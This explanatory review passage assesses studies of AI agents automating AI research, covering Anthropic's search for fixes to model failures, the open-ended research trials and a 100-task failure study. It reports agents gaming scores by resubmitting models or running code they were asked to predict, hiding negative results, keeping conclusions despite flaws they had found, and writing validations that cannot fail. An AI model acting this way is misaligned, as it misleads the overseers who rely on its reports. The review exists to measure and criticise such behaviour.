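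The team does not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. The best of that many noisy scores also overstates the method's true quality (see the previous section).

On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities, so the agents could win with any method that did both. The margin also depends on which human ideas the agents are compared with. For deception, a chart in Anthropic's short account of the study shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the average human proposal, but according to the text, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

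The cost comparison is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the GPUs. At the $150 an hour the team paid its researchers, 240 hours of human work would have cost $36,000. Even if people who could revise their ideas had done somewhat better, a company might still prefer to have agents search first and people refine the results, the division of work that Chen and colleagues suggest.

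The check on general abilities was weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse than the original, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't. In optimizing what the score measured, the agents may have weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which the score did little to protect.

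A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 trials. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. In the earlier study, an agent that was supposed to predict whether code was correct ran the code instead, and the researchers disqualified the entry.

In a final experiment that was closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimized its data for this same audit. Neither study has shown agents improving on Anthropic's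 own production training.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no program could score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One paper asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect changes in the character of the data a tabular model receives.

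Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own computing and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the persona paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven experts surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

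The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early ideas in them. But the agents tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal exists, an inference one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

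An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, but it listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their external reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

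Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. The agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes over time, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the most promising one properly.

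The study tested only two research questions, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These are good reasons not to generalise from the scores, but the papers received a 1 and a 2 out of 6, so a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected both too.

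### Flaws that agents find and leave in

A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. In 70 of them the agent received an unresolved question and no score, and in the other 30 it had a number to improve. Eight combinations of language model and agent software each attempted every task once. Another AI agent then checked the logs, code, data and report of all 800 runs for 45 types of failure, and found an average of 16 of these types per run.

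| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a critical flaw in its own work but reports the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| It overclaims and hides negative results | 78.1% |
| Its method doesn't support its conclusion | 77.5% |
| Its code differs from the method it describes | 72.1% |
| It takes shortcuts, such as a validation that can't fail | 69.0% |

In one run, an agent had to forecast a building's heating and cooling needs. It noticed that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line fix, and it still opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline.

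Engineering problems such as crashes made up only 7.9% of the failures found. This agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues observed, but the figure depends on how finely the team divided each kind of failure. Only 7 of the 45 types concern engineering, so even if failures were spread evenly across the types, engineering problems would make up only 16%.

The 82.5% figure is also less certain than it looks. The AI judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of failures that includes this one, because people find it harder to agree on them.

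Scoring did not prevent bad research. One of the 30 scored tasks asked the agent to learn the solutions of equations from examples. The agent noticed that the instructions gave sin(π*x*) as the exact solution of one equation, and it submitted that formula without reading the training data. The formula's error was close to zero, so the submission would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the score.

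Other work describes similar weaknesses. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, includes an error category called "laziness" for agents that run an experiment on very few samples. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Few people who receive an agent's report will have spent months on the same question, as Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had.

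### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies also measure the share of their own research that agents do. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and outsiders can't check them because they don't have the underlying records.

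Even an accurate figure for the share of projects led by agents would be hard to interpret. If people at a company lead 100 projects a month and agents add 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, agents lead 35 of 135 projects, or 26%. But people do as much as before, and the extra experiments may teach the company little. The share would also be 26% if agents took over 26 of the original 100 projects, but the effect on people's work would be much larger.

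OpenAI reported in the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60% of all such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. An intervention can be anything from granting access to a file to correcting the whole approach, and only the second would show that the agents lack judgement.

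### Other explanations of the pattern

Clear scoring may not explain the successes, because the tasks also differed in length, in how closely they resembled the agents' training, and in who chose them.

Agents may do worse on longer tasks, but the time between results may matter more than the length of the whole project. Fast feedback is part of the original argument that this research is easy to automate. Agents in the scored studies usually got a result within an hour or two, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked on one paper for six days and gradually forgot instructions such as the page limit. But they made their most damaging decisions early, within the first five hours in one project and the first fourteen in the other. Anthropic's searches succeeded even though they lasted two to five days in total.

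Another possible cause is that language models train on a lot of code, much of it with tests that show whether it works. Their training data contains far fewer records of researchers abandoning a weak idea after a month, since people rarely publish those. This would explain why the same agents were good at engineering and poor at choosing experiments. If so, they might also struggle with an unfamiliar kind of problem even if it could be scored perfectly. The agents in *RECLAIM* had an exact number to reproduce and still failed most of the time.

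The choice of tasks probably explains some of the pattern too. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a first problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Kirgis and colleagues chose questions at the level of a leading conference, and say that agents might do better on more routine research. Agents with a score also only had to beat a starting program or a baseline, whereas agents without one had to write a publishable paper. Most of the 45 improvements to training recipes would probably not have made a publishable paper either.

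Two experiments partly separate these explanations. The first is a control in the study of training recipes. Over 200 Parameter Golf trials, agents that could read the log of earlier results found 16 improvements and reached 1.0731 bits per byte. Agents that saw only the current best score found three and reached 1.0774. The task, the amount of code and the choice of problem were the same, so these cannot explain the difference. But each version ran only once, and the control tested the effect of access to past results, not the effect of clear scoring.

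Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted statistical models that are both accurate and easy to interpret. People usually have to judge interpretability, but *AGENTIC-IMODELS* scores it by having a language model read a printed description of each fitted model and answer questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input.

Agents worked with 43 of these tests, and their improvements held up on 157 unseen ones. One of their models predicted nearly as well as the best existing model and passed 71% of those unseen tests, compared with 17% for the existing model. So the agents could make progress on this subject once they had a score. However, the score only measures what a language model can work out from the description, and people may not find the same descriptions clearer.

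The 100 tasks of Fei and colleagues can't show how clear scoring affects what agents achieve. The scored and unscored tasks come from different fields and require different kinds of contribution, so the team reports them separately and doesn't compare them.

A better test would vary the possible causes independently. Researchers could give agents the same kind of question with and without a score during the search, and with results every half hour or only every two days. They could draw half of the questions at random from a conference's submissions and let developers choose the other half. Experts who don't know which conditions produced each paper would judge all the papers by one standard.

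This gives eight combinations. With ten runs of each, every comparison would have 40 runs on each side, which is about enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. At $3,000 per run, the agents would cost $240,000, plus the GPUs and the reviewers' time. If a score helped equally whether results were fast or slow and whether questions were random or chosen, clear scoring would be the best explanation. The role of code needs a separate test, such as a well-scored problem in a programming language the agents have hardly seen.
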